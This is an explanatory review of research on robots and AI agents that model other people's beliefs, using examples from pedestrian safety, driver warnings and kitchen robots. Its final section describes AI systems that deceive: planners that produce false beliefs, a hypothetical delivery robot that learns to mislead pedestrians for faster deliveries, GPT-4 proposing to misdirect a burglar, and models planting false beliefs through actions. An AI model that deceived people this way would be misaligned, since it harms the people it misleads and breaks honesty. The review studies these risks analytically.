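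Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both had braked at 7 m/s², the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car.

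In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects that this comparison starts too late. Koopman points out that Waymo's model measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible, but not whether the car should already have been more cautious, given that a child appearing between vehicles is ordinary at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

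Waymo's figures suggest that driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. This car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking equally hard from the same spot, but starting below about 15.9 mph (√253), would have stopped before the point of impact. The NTSB places the crash about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. This is a rough estimate, because the published speeds are rounded and real braking isn't constant, but it supports Koopman's view that speed before the child appeared mattered as well as reaction time.

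The car may still have taken the risk into account. It was travelling 8 mph below the limit, possibly because it had slowed for the school or the queue, or only because it was still picking up speed after a turn. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the school and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

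NHTSA later asked Waymo for the car's planned path, its predictions of what other road users would do, and an account of how its cars detect school zones and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the car estimated the chance that a child was hidden in the queue. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over cars passing stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In that situation, the car doesn't need to estimate whether a child is hidden, because US traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a bus that is loading or unloading, whether or not they can see anyone.

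## Stepping in when another agent is about to be harmed

To help the pedestrian as a bystander, the delivery robot has to predict the danger, judge whether the risk justifies interfering, and choose between a warning and a more forceful action.

### A spiking network that predicts danger to others

Zhao and colleagues built a bystander from *spiking neurons*, which imitate how nerve cells signal. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, sends a pulse (a spike) when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets. The network has four modules, each loosely based on a brain area.

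| Module | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | What the bystander sees, and information about the other agent | What the other agent can see | None (fixed connections) |
| Policy inference | Positions of visible agents now and one step ago | Reckless, experienced or cautious | Reward-modulated spike timing |
| Action prediction | The other agent's inferred view and policy | Its next move: up, down, left, right or stay | Reward-modulated spike timing |
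| State evaluation | The other agent's predicted next state | Safe or unsafe | Spike timing alone |

In the street example, the first module would remove the car from the robot's view, because the pedestrian can't see it. The second might classify the pedestrian as experienced. The third would predict that the pedestrian will step into the road, since an experienced pedestrian who sees no car keeps walking. The fourth would classify the result as unsafe.

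*Spike-timing-dependent plasticity* strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the sending neuron fires just after. The reward-modulated version stores a brief record of this timing, the eligibility trace e, and uses a reward r to set the change in the connection's weight w:

change in w = e × r

When the action module predicts correctly, r is 1 and the connections that contributed to the prediction grow stronger; when it predicts wrongly, r is −1 and they grow weaker. The policy module's reward is 1 − 2 × |predicted policy − true policy|, which also reaches its maximum of 1 when the prediction is correct. The state evaluation module learns without a reward. In training, collisions make its "unsafe" neurons fire, and the timing rule links these neurons to the states that occur with collisions.

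A separate network moves the bystander towards its own goal. If the state evaluation module outputs "unsafe", a fixed rule takes over and the bystander stops the other agent from making its move.

### The grid experiments

The researchers tested the network on a 7 × 7 grid with a bystander, two pedestrians and walls that block the agents' views. Each agent had its own goal to reach. They trained three kinds of pedestrian by giving them different rewards:

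- Reckless pedestrians earned a reward only for getting closer to their goal.
- Experienced pedestrians also lost 5 points for a collision, so they learned to avoid agents they could see.
- Cautious pedestrians had the same penalty and also earned a reward for moving away from nearby walls, where a hidden agent might appear.

The bystander has to work out both what a pedestrian can see and what policy they follow, because experienced pedestrians are in danger mainly when a wall hides someone from them, while reckless ones are in danger even with a clear view.

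The network trained for 300 episodes. In the tests, the first pedestrian was always reckless, and Zhao and colleagues ran 100 random layouts with each kind of second pedestrian. Every agent received a score:

score = max(50 − 3 × steps − 40 if it collided − 10 if it helped, 0)

With the network, collisions clearly fell for reckless and experienced pedestrians and barely changed for cautious ones, who had few to begin with. The bystander's average score was 35.93 with a reckless second pedestrian, 37.28 with an experienced one and 37.76 with a cautious one.

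The paper doesn't report how often the bystander helped, but we can estimate it roughly from the scores. The bystander loses 10 points when it helps. If it almost never helped cautious pedestrians and its runs were otherwise alike, the gap of 1.83 points between cautious and reckless means it helped in about 18 of the 100 reckless runs. For experienced pedestrians, the gap of 0.48 means about 5 runs. The reported spread of the reckless scores, ±3.83, fits this estimate, because losing 10 points in 18% of runs would give a standard deviation of about 3.8.

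The same calculation also applies to Brain-ToM, an older model that assumes every other agent behaves like the bystander. Its scores of 36.00, 36.18 and 36.26 suggest that it stepped in about 15 to 18 times per 100 runs, whatever the pedestrian's policy. With cautious pedestrians, the newer network therefore seems to have avoided about 15 interventions per 100 runs, most of them probably needless. This is the study's best evidence that inferring policies is useful.

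### How far the results support the claims

The evidence that the bystander protects others is weaker. Zhao and colleagues show the fall in collisions only in histograms and don't give collision rates. For Brain-ToM, the older model, they report the bystander's scores but not the pedestrians' collisions, so it may have protected pedestrians just as well while interfering more often. They also didn't test a simple rule such as stopping anyone about to walk past the end of a wall.

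The policy module's reward depends on each training agent's true policy, which the researchers knew because they had created the agents. A robot on a street would not know pedestrians' true policies. The action module would be easier to train there, since the robot could compare its predictions with what pedestrians do next. Stopping a pedestrian also always works in the grid, but a real robot's attempt could fail.

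The paper concludes that the bystander helps others as much as possible while minimising its own losses, but the bystander never learned to make that trade-off. It helps because a fixed rule requires it to, and helping only lowers its own score. An agent trained to maximise this score would learn not to help the pedestrians.

### When helping is worth its cost

The bystander would have a reason to help if it counted the pedestrian's loss as its own. Suppose it believes that the pedestrian will collide with probability p, and that stopping them will certainly prevent this. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 40p, and helping costs 10, so helping pays when

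40p > 10, or p > 0.25

The threshold depends on whose losses the bystander counts and how well its help works:

- A collision between two pedestrians costs each of them 40 points. If the bystander counts both losses, it should help when p is above 0.125.
- Stopping a pedestrian delays them by a step, which costs 3 points. Counting that delay and only one pedestrian's collision raises the threshold to 13 ÷ 40, or about 0.33.
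- If help works only half the time, the basic threshold doubles to 0.5.
- Scores can't fall below zero, so a pedestrian who would otherwise finish with 35 points can lose only 35. This raises the basic threshold to about 0.29.

In general, helping is worthwhile when p is greater than c ÷ (q × L), where p is the probability that the other agent will be harmed without help, c is the helper's loss from helping, q is the probability that help works, and L is the loss it would prevent. The spiking network can't apply this rule because its last module outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". It would need to output a probability, as the belief-based planners in earlier sections do.

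### Valuing others through one's own experience

A designer can also make an agent value another's situation by having it imagine being there. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, did this with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value Q of each action in each state. Their Empathic DQN learns these values from its own rewards. It then constructs an imagined state in which it has swapped places with the other agent, and trains a second network towards a weighted average:

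β × [r + γ max Q(s′, a)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s′ swapped, a)

Here r is the agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, and "max" gives the value of the best available action. The selfishness weight β is 1 for an ordinary DQN and 0 for an agent that optimizes only for the other agent.

In one experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random, and each could harm the other in a collision. The robot earned 1 point for each step it stayed operative. A selfish robot had an incentive to harm the cat because this removed the only danger. Robots with lower β harmed the cat less, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time. In a second experiment, a robot and a human collected batteries, with each extra battery worth less than the last. Their rewards were most equal at β = 0.5, while a robot with β = 0.25 collected fewer batteries than the human.

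The "max" in the second term assumes that the other agent will take whichever action the robot would consider best. The robot would therefore expect even a pedestrian who hasn't seen the car to wait, and would see no need to help. Bussmann and colleagues also wrote the place-swapping step by hand and let the robot imagine the cat's surroundings even when the cat was out of sight. *EMOTE* (2023) replaced the hand-written swap with a network that learns to construct the imagined state.

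Swapping places also assumes that both agents want the same things. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. Tong, Lu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). Their experiments are based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

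The agent moves on a small grid and earns 1 point for reaching its goal, minus 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, but its reward includes no bonus for a rescue or penalty for the damage. If it walks into a vat itself, it stays trapped until the episode ends, which gives it experience of being trapped.

The agent learns several extra value functions Qᵢ, each for a different set of randomly generated rewards. A trapped agent can't reach most of these rewards, so being trapped has a low value under nearly all of them. An empathy term then measures how much an action a would improve the other agent's situation compared with doing nothing:

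empathy = average over i of [Qᵢ(other's state, a) − Qᵢ(other's state, do nothing)]

A similar term penalises actions that reduce the Qᵢ values of the agent's own state, to discourage needless damage. The researchers tested the two terms separately and together in six layouts. The table gives their main results.

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | Plus damage penalty | Plus empathy | Plus both |
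|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on direct route, nobody inside: vats intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| C-shaped layout, nobody inside: vats intact | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |
| Person in vat on direct route: rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in vat to the side: rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped layout with a person: rescued | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Rescue requiring a detour: rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
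| Rescue requiring a detour: vats intact | 97.3% | 100% | 56.1% | 51.9% |

The agent with only the task reward rescued someone in 98.7% of episodes when the vat was in its way, and never when the vat was off to the side. A rescue on its own is therefore poor evidence of concern for others. Empathic DQN also did well in these tests when the trapped person was close to its route, and poorly when reaching them took a detour.

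The empathy term clearly causes the rescues, but the damage penalty works less reliably. Tong and colleagues write that their agent avoids smashing vats when nobody is trapped, but in the C-shaped layout a third of the vats were still broken. In the detour layout, slightly fewer vats stayed intact with both terms than with the empathy term alone.

The agent in these experiments sees the whole grid, and the trapped person never moves. The harm has already happened and is visible, so the agent doesn't need to infer anyone's beliefs or predict what they will do. The robot on the pavement, however, has to act before the harm happens. It also can't learn how bad a collision is for a pedestrian by being hit by cars itself, so its designer would have to supply that value some other way.

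### Helping only when a false belief matters

People hold many harmless false beliefs, and a robot that corrected all of them would annoy them. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot watching people in a simulated home can tell when to step in. The robot may act at any time. In one scene, a man is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent until he looks for the apple and fails to find it, and then bring it to him from the refrigerator.

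The MindClaw system keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it is. A controller then chooses whether to update the table, reason about someone's mental state, act or do nothing. The robot acts only if a person is wrong about where an object is and the mistake is stopping them from doing something.

MindClaw stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes where someone needed help, and stayed silent in 99.9% of those where nobody did. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model connected directly to the simulator, stepped in at the right time in 10.6% and stayed silent in 99.5%. MindClaw completed the task in 14.4% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 3.8%. Without the belief table, MindClaw never completed the task.

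High silence rates can be misleading. The video model OneThinker never did anything, so it scored 100% for silence and 50% on the benchmark's combined measure, which is the average of the two rates. MindClaw's combined score of 67.8% is less impressive than it looks, because it missed almost two thirds of the cases where someone needed help.

With the lost apple, the robot can wait until David's mistake gets in his way, because he loses only a little time. The pedestrian's false belief doesn't get in their way until the car arrives, so in dangerous situations the robot has to act on the predicted consequences of a belief.

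### Warning drivers of what they have missed

Driver assistance is the main practical use of this idea, but its warnings are often needless. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gideon et al., 2024) cites a study of 2,033 forward collision warnings in real cars, in which observers rated 92.2% as a nuisance or as cases where a crash was unlikely. Drivers who get too many such alerts may stop responding to them or switch the system off.

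A conventional system warns the driver when the car ahead is closer than a calculated safe distance. It ignores whether the driver has been watching. Biswas and colleagues assume that a driver who looks away imagines the car ahead continuing at the speed it had when they last saw it. If it has slowed since then, the system adds a distance proportional to the difference:

extra warning distance = α × (speed the driver imagines − actual speed)

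With α set to about 1.8, the system warns a driver about 9 metres earlier if they last saw the car ahead doing 15 m/s and it has since slowed to 10 m/s. If the driver has been watching, the last-seen and current speeds are the same, so the warning isn't given any earlier.

The researchers tested this on recorded alerts, using the majority view of three observers as the correct answer. The attention-aware system gave 11 of the 15 warnings that the observers thought necessary, and the conventional one gave 6. But the attention-aware system's false alarm rate was 29%, compared with 16% for the conventional one. The paper says the method reduces false positives, but this comparison shows the opposite.

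If both systems performed this way on all 2,033 original alerts, about 18% of the warnings from either one would be justified. The attention-aware system would catch nearly twice as many real dangers as the other and raise nearly twice as many false alarms. This projection is rough because the researchers chose the test cases to include more distraction and danger than usual.

Such systems also need to know what the driver has noticed. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), most of them estimate this by matching the driver's gaze to objects around the car. Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tested how well gaze indicates what drivers notice, using 13 drivers making left turns at busy intersections. The drivers looked directly at or very near 72.8% of the road users who mattered, but a minute later they recognised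 only 36.1% of them in photographs. Where they had looked did not predict whom they would recognise. They had probably forgotten some road users by then, so the test may underestimate what they noticed at the time.

In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues avoided the delay by having 20 people in a driving simulator press a button whenever they noticed a vehicle or pedestrian. A rule that counted an object as noticed if the driver's gaze had touched it in the past ten seconds was right 46.9% of the time, while always answering "not noticed" would have been right 53.0% of the time. A neural network that used the gaze history and the positions of all the objects reached 72.3%. In *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*, Biswas (2024) combined a model of this kind with an estimate of which objects matter to the car's plans, but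 demonstrated the resulting warnings only on replayed simulator drives.

Awareness can also help predict whether a driver will brake. Roth and colleagues tested their model of driver and pedestrian awareness on 93 encounters recorded from a real vehicle. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model predicted 27% of collisions 1.5 seconds ahead, compared with 18% for a version that considered only the pedestrian's awareness. Both versions predicted nearly all collisions 0.75 seconds ahead, but that leaves little time to react.

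A system that is unsure can also wait for more evidence. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a driver-warning system that chooses each second whether to stay silent, observe or alert. Choosing "observe" delays the warning and changes which video frames the system examines next. The system flagged danger at some point in 88% of the videos that contained an event. However, only 19% of the seconds it flagged fell within the five seconds before an event, barely more than the best earlier system's 18%. It also doesn't model what the driver has noticed, so even a correct alert may be about a danger the driver has already seen.

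False alarms are also a problem when hazards are hidden. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for vehicles before they come into view. An earlier method detected every vehicle, on average 2.3 seconds in advance, but produced 350 false alarms per hour when no vehicle was coming. The new method cut this to 107 per hour, which is still one every 34 seconds, but it detected only 88% of the vehicles. The false alarm estimate is based on only about six minutes of recordings without a hazard.

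These rates show why the cost c in the intervention threshold should include more than the effort of helping. If the robot values a collision at −1,000 and a horn blast at −1, it should sound the horn whenever the danger exceeds 0.001. It would then honk at a large share of the people who walk past the van, and they would soon learn to ignore it. Each false alarm lowers q, the probability that the next warning works.

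### Warning or blocking

Whether to warn or block depends largely on why the pedestrian is in danger. Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.3 and penalties are measured in the units of the grid experiment. Blocking the pedestrian carries a penalty of 10 points and always works. A warning carries a penalty of 1 point, and an unaware pedestrian heeds it 80% of the time, but a reckless one ignores it.

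If the robot is 90% sure that a pedestrian heading for a collision is unaware, a warning is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 40 − 1 ≈ 7.6 points, while blocking is worth 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2. If the probability that the pedestrian is unaware is only 20%, a warning is worth about 0.9 points and blocking is the better choice. A robot that estimated only the danger, and not the pedestrian's belief, would have to treat both cases the same way.

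Blocking also raises a question of autonomy, which these numbers don't measure. A warning tells an unaware pedestrian about the car and lets them decide what to do, but blocking someone who has seen the car and chosen to run for the bus replaces their judgement with the robot's. Bussmann and colleagues mention a "platinum rule" of treating others as they would want to be treated, and by that rule many people would accept a shout but not a robot in their way. The case for blocking is stronger when the pedestrian's choice also endangers others, such as a driver who has to swerve. But robots make mistakes, and a needless block could leave someone standing in the road, which is worse than the brief distraction a needless warning usually causes.

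Warnings take time to work. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) uses reaction times measured at crosswalk signals, which average 0.84 seconds for attentive pedestrians and 1.87 seconds for distracted ones. If the warning comes only once the pedestrian could see the car past the van, less than two seconds may remain, leaving a distracted pedestrian almost no time to move after reacting. The robot can see the car earlier, so it can warn the pedestrian before they leave the kerb. Nobody has tested whether pedestrians would notice the light and bell on the paper's system and act on them in time.

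The form of the warning also matters. In a virtual reality experiment with pedestrians crossing near automated trucks that blocked their view, *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) found that a warning sound made people feel more at risk but did little to help them locate the danger. A warning projected onto the road where the paths would cross helped them locate it and adjust how they crossed. A horn from the pavement could make the pedestrian look towards the robot instead of the car, so a light on the road just past the van may be the better warning.

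## Avoiding actions that leave others with false beliefs

The robot warns a pedestrian in order to change what they believe, but its ordinary movements can also mislead people by accident. Klassen and colleagues describe such unintended effects on belief as epistemic side effects. To avoid the harmful ones, the robot needs a reward that falls when it misleads someone.

### Three kinds of side effect on beliefs

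Klassen and colleagues separate knowledge from belief by requiring knowledge to be true. A person can therefore lose knowledge without changing their mind. If someone secretly eats the chocolate cake in a shared fridge, their flatmate still believes there is cake for after dinner but no longer knows it.

The side effects come in three kinds:

- False beliefs. An agent can cause one by communicating something untrue, by acting in a way that others misread, or by changing the world unseen, as with the cake. In Klassen and colleagues' street example, somebody tells a driver to turn right. The driver wrongly infers that this person has checked for cyclists, and hits one.
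- Ignorance. A robot that moves objects to unknown places leaves people not knowing where to find them.
- Harmful true beliefs. Bob believes that the mall is closed, and that it would be safe if it were open. It is in fact open, but there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him that it is open, so he goes and gets infected.

Bob's case shows that telling the truth isn't always enough, because he combined a true statement with a false belief he already had. The delivery robot could create the same problem by correctly announcing that a bus has arrived across the road. A pedestrian who wrongly thinks the road is clear might then run across to catch it.

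### Counting what others can still achieve

The method for avoiding these effects grew out of earlier work on physical ones. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, mostly consider an agent that finishes its task before anyone else starts theirs. The agent earns its usual reward r, multiplied by a weight α₁, at every step. At the last step it also receives a term for the state s′ in which it leaves the world:

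α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a value function that somebody else might have, giving the total reward they can expect starting from s′. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it averages over possible value functions, weighting each by its probability P(V). The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's expected reward count.

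One experiment shows how much α₂ matters. In it, two agents each need the only key to a factory, where they have to make a box. Because the agents act at the same time, the experiment uses a version that adds the second agent's reward at every step instead of its value at the end.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
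| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. If the weight is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

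If a reward term is added only at the end, an agent that expects it to be negative can also have a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and the agent always has a way to finish. Stalling forever then loses the agent more reward than any final penalty would.

### Adding what the human has observed

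The term V(s′) assumes that the next person sees the whole state. A person with a limited view chooses actions based on what they have observed, so the same state can have different values for them. Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value that depends on two things, V(h, s). The robot's reward becomes

- before the last step: α₁ × r
- at the last step: α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × E[V(h, s)]

Here h is the history of what the human observed while the robot acted, and s is the true state the robot leaves behind. E is the average over the value functions the human might have. The discount γ and the two weights work as before.

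The earlier street example, with 4 points for crossing and a loss of 20 if a car is coming, shows why the value must depend on both h and s. A pedestrian who has seen only the side of the van expects 2 points from crossing and so crosses, while one who has seen the robot's warning light waits.

| What the pedestrian has observed | Value if a car is coming | Value if the road is clear |
|---|---|---|
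| Only the side of the van | −16 | 4 |
| The robot's warning light | 0 | 0 |

If the robot considered only the state s, it couldn't tell whether a coming car would result in −16 or 0. If it considered only the history h, it would get the pedestrian's own estimate of 2, which doesn't reflect the danger because it is based on their false belief. With both, the robot can use h to predict what the pedestrian will do and s to work out what will happen to them.

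This reward also pays the robot for making the human better off than they were at the start. A designer who only wants it to avoid doing harm can replace the average with

min(E[V(h, s)], E[V(⟨⟩, s₀)])

where s₀ is the starting state and ⟨⟩ is an empty history. The starting state serves as a *reference state*, and the robot earns nothing for improving on it. Suppose the pedestrian was already going to step in front of the car, a value of −16. A warning would raise this to 0, but the minimum stays at −16, so the robot has no reason to warn them. If the pedestrian was going to wait and the robot's movements led them to cross, the value would fall from 0 to −16 and the robot would lose reward. The variant therefore discourages misleading people without encouraging the rescues described in the previous section.

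Another difference is that *Be Considerate* takes the minimum separately for each possible value function, while the later paper takes it after averaging over them. Suppose the robot rearranges a kitchen in a way that leaves a person who wants the dishes 7 points worse off and a person who wants the utensils 7 points better off, and each is equally likely. The average doesn't change, so the later version gives no penalty. The earlier version counts the loss but not the gain, so its average penalty is 3.5.

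### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the method without the reference state on a small grid. A robot cooks a meal and leaves before a human comes in. The robot sees everything, but the human can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot did. The robot and the human each lose 1 point for every action they take. The robot's own reward has a weight of 1 and the human's value has a weight of 4.01.

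The researchers compared three robots. One used the new method and one had an ordinary reward for cooking. The third also counted the human's value, but assumed the human could see everything. The table gives the human's extra reward after each robot's actions, and how much reward the robot lost by using the new method.

| Experiment | New method | Ordinary reward | Assuming the human sees everything | Cost to the robot of the new method |
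|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: human wants the dishes and will check both cupboards | 0 | −7 | 0 | 4 |
| B: human wants the utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| C: human wants the dishes but will check only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ (never finds them) | 0 | 4 |
| D: floor is wet, with a warning sign | 0 | −10 | −10 | 2 |
| E: a cupboard contains expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 | 1 |

In the first three experiments, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both, and doesn't know which the human will want. With the ordinary reward, the robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest, whereas with the new method it puts each item back where the human expects to find it.

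In experiment D, the human can't see that the floor is wet but can see a "Wet Floor" sign. If the robot takes the quickest path, it knocks the sign over, and the human then slips. With the new method, the robot goes around the sign.

The robot that assumes the human sees everything also knocks the sign over. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain why in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier workshop version. The robot assumes the human can already see the wet floor, so it assigns no value to the sign or to anything else that only provides information. A delivery robot with the same assumption would have no reason to avoid parking where it blocks a pedestrian's last clear view of the road.

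The same assumption causes the small loss in experiment B. The robot moves the utensils to the right-hand cupboard, which is closer, but the human doesn't know they are there and looks in the corner first. The robot's good results in A and C are partly luck, because it puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, where the dishes already were. If the human who checks only one cupboard had wanted the utensils, they would presumably never have found them.

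The cupboard results also depend on the high weight given to the human. The robot loses 4 points by putting everything back. If it leaves everything in the corner, the human loses 7 points half of the time, or 3.5 on average. With equal weights, the robot would prefer to leave everything in the corner. The wet floor result depends less on the weight. The robot loses 2 points by avoiding the sign and spares the human a loss of 10, so it would avoid the sign at any weight above 0.2.

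Experiment E tests a case in which a true belief leads to harm. If the robot leaves a cupboard door open, the human sees the food inside but not that it has expired, eats it and gets sick. With the new method, the robot uses one step to close the door. This prevents the harm by keeping the human unaware of the food, but someone who opens the cupboard the next day could still get sick. Throwing the food away or telling the human that it has expired would be better, but the robot can do neither. The workshop paper notes the wider risk that systems which manage people's mental states could become oppressive, such as a news app that hides bad news to avoid upsetting the reader.

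These experiments are good evidence that the formula works as intended when the robot has a good model of the human. Klassen and colleagues designed each scene to illustrate one point and wrote the possible human policies by hand. Only experiment C included a human whose policy the robot hadn't considered, and putting things back happened to suit that human too.

### What the reward leaves out

A robot on a real street would not be given the pedestrian's possible policies. Klassen and colleagues suggest that it might learn them through inverse reinforcement learning. Another method, suggested in the workshop paper, is for the robot to sample possible reward functions, train a simulated human on each and estimate the resulting values. This assumes that the robot and the human have equivalent actions and that the robot knows what the human can observe. The line-of-sight calculations described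 earlier could help with the second assumption, but the first is harder to meet because a small wheeled robot doesn't move like a pedestrian.

The method also doesn't represent the human's beliefs directly, but only through the policies. This makes it hard to handle someone who is trying to find something out, such as where an object is. It also means that the robot is penalised for causing a false belief only if the belief lowers the human's expected reward. If the robot stops at the kerb and misleads a pedestrian into crossing, but no car comes, the robot receives no penalty, even though the pedestrian may make the same mistake another time.

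A designer with an explicit estimate of the pedestrian's belief could penalise the false belief itself. Suppose a car is coming, and the pedestrian thought the probability of this was 0.1 before the robot stopped and 0.02 afterwards. The robot has made the pedestrian's belief less accurate, and could lose reward for the difference even if the car misses them. The designer has to compare both beliefs with the truth. Klassen and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal to reward a robot for keeping a person's belief stable, but point out that this may be undesirable when the world is changing.

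The kitchen setup also assumes that the human acts only after the robot has finished. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues think this is a reasonable approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are out, but it doesn't fit a pedestrian and a delivery robot, which act at the same time. The version of *Be Considerate* for simultaneous action could handle this case, but its experiments gave the second agent a fixed policy and didn't test false beliefs.

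People also forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and fail to draw obvious conclusions, and people on the same street may want different things. Klassen and colleagues do not settle when a robot should avoid changing someone's beliefs at all. For example, most people find it acceptable for parents to tell their children about the tooth fairy, even though this gives the children a false belief.

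### Planning with explicit beliefs

The group's next step was to represent beliefs directly, in planning instead of reinforcement learning. A planner receives a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, add preferences about what other agents believe at the end. Among the plans that reach the goal, the best one satisfies the most preferences, weighted by importance. They define four types for any agent and any fact:

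- truth: the agent correctly believes the fact
- misconception: the agent believes it, but it is false
- oblivious: the agent considers it possible
- conscious: the agent believes it, whether or not it is true.

The researchers translated these problems into ordinary planning problems and proved that the best plan for the translated problem is also the best for the original. They tested the method on puzzles in which agents walk around and make announcements, true or false, that others may believe. In the largest puzzle, which had eight other agents, a plan for the goal alone took 7 steps. When giving everyone correct beliefs was also an objective, the planner found a 32-step plan that satisfied 60 preferences, out of at most 64 that could be satisfied.

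Finding that plan took about a minute, which is far too slow for a robot beside a road. The tests included only beliefs about facts, and the method scales poorly to beliefs about other people's beliefs. It also treats each belief as either held or not, so it can't represent a pedestrian who thinks there is a 10% chance of a car.

Little work has followed up on the original problem. As of January 2026, Klassen's publication list contained no later reinforcement learning paper on epistemic side effects. Tong and colleagues' damage penalty, described in the previous section, covers only physical effects. The closest successors come from research on robots that share a task with a person. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a planner that predicts where the person's beliefs will differ from the robot's, for instance because the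 two have been apart, and estimates what the person will work out when they meet again. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) addresses disagreements between a user and an assistive robot about the state of the world. Both papers concern a partner in the robot's task, unlike the pedestrian, who has no part in the delivery.

### A model of beliefs also helps an agent deceive

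The planner in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* can mislead nearly as well as it can inform. When the researchers kept the same eight-agent puzzle and changed only the preferences, so that they favoured misconceptions, the planner found a 27-step plan that satisfied 52 preferences out of a possible maximum of at most 64. Similarly, a negative α₂ in the kitchen method would reward the robot for leaving people worse off, including by misleading them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues and the workshop paper both warn of such misuse.

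Deception can also arise without a malicious designer. Suppose the delivery robot gets more reward for faster deliveries and can predict what pedestrians will conclude from its movements. It might learn to edge forward as if it couldn't stop, so that people wait for it. The kitchen reward would discourage this only weakly, because each pedestrian loses just a second or two.

A robot that doesn't model beliefs might mislead people by accident, but it couldn't plan to. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) builds this difference into its experiments on models that process images and text. In its competitive setting, an agent that ignores others' beliefs walks to a box containing a reward, which reveals the box's location. An agent that represents the other's beliefs gives misleading cues about where the box is. In the cooperative setting, an agent with this ability uses it to make its cues clearer.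 *AI Deception* (2025) lists theory of mind among the abilities that make deception possible. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) identifies invasion of privacy and the exploitation of other AI agents as further risks.

Language models have had some of this ability for several years. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Hagendorff in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to another room, while an older GPT-3 model failed at even simple deception.

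*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can change beliefs through actions alone. A model receives a list of beliefs that characters should hold, and can move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their settings. Characters believe only what they have witnessed. For example, to make Olivia think that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception, the model can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. The kitchen robot also misled the human by moving the dishes unseen, but here the false belief is the goal.

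The researchers gave 600 tasks to six models and had 40 people complete 15 tasks each. In 440 of the tasks, the goal included at least one false belief. The success rates for the other 160 can be calculated from the variances the paper reports.

| | Only true beliefs | At least one false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Human participants | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% |
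| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% |
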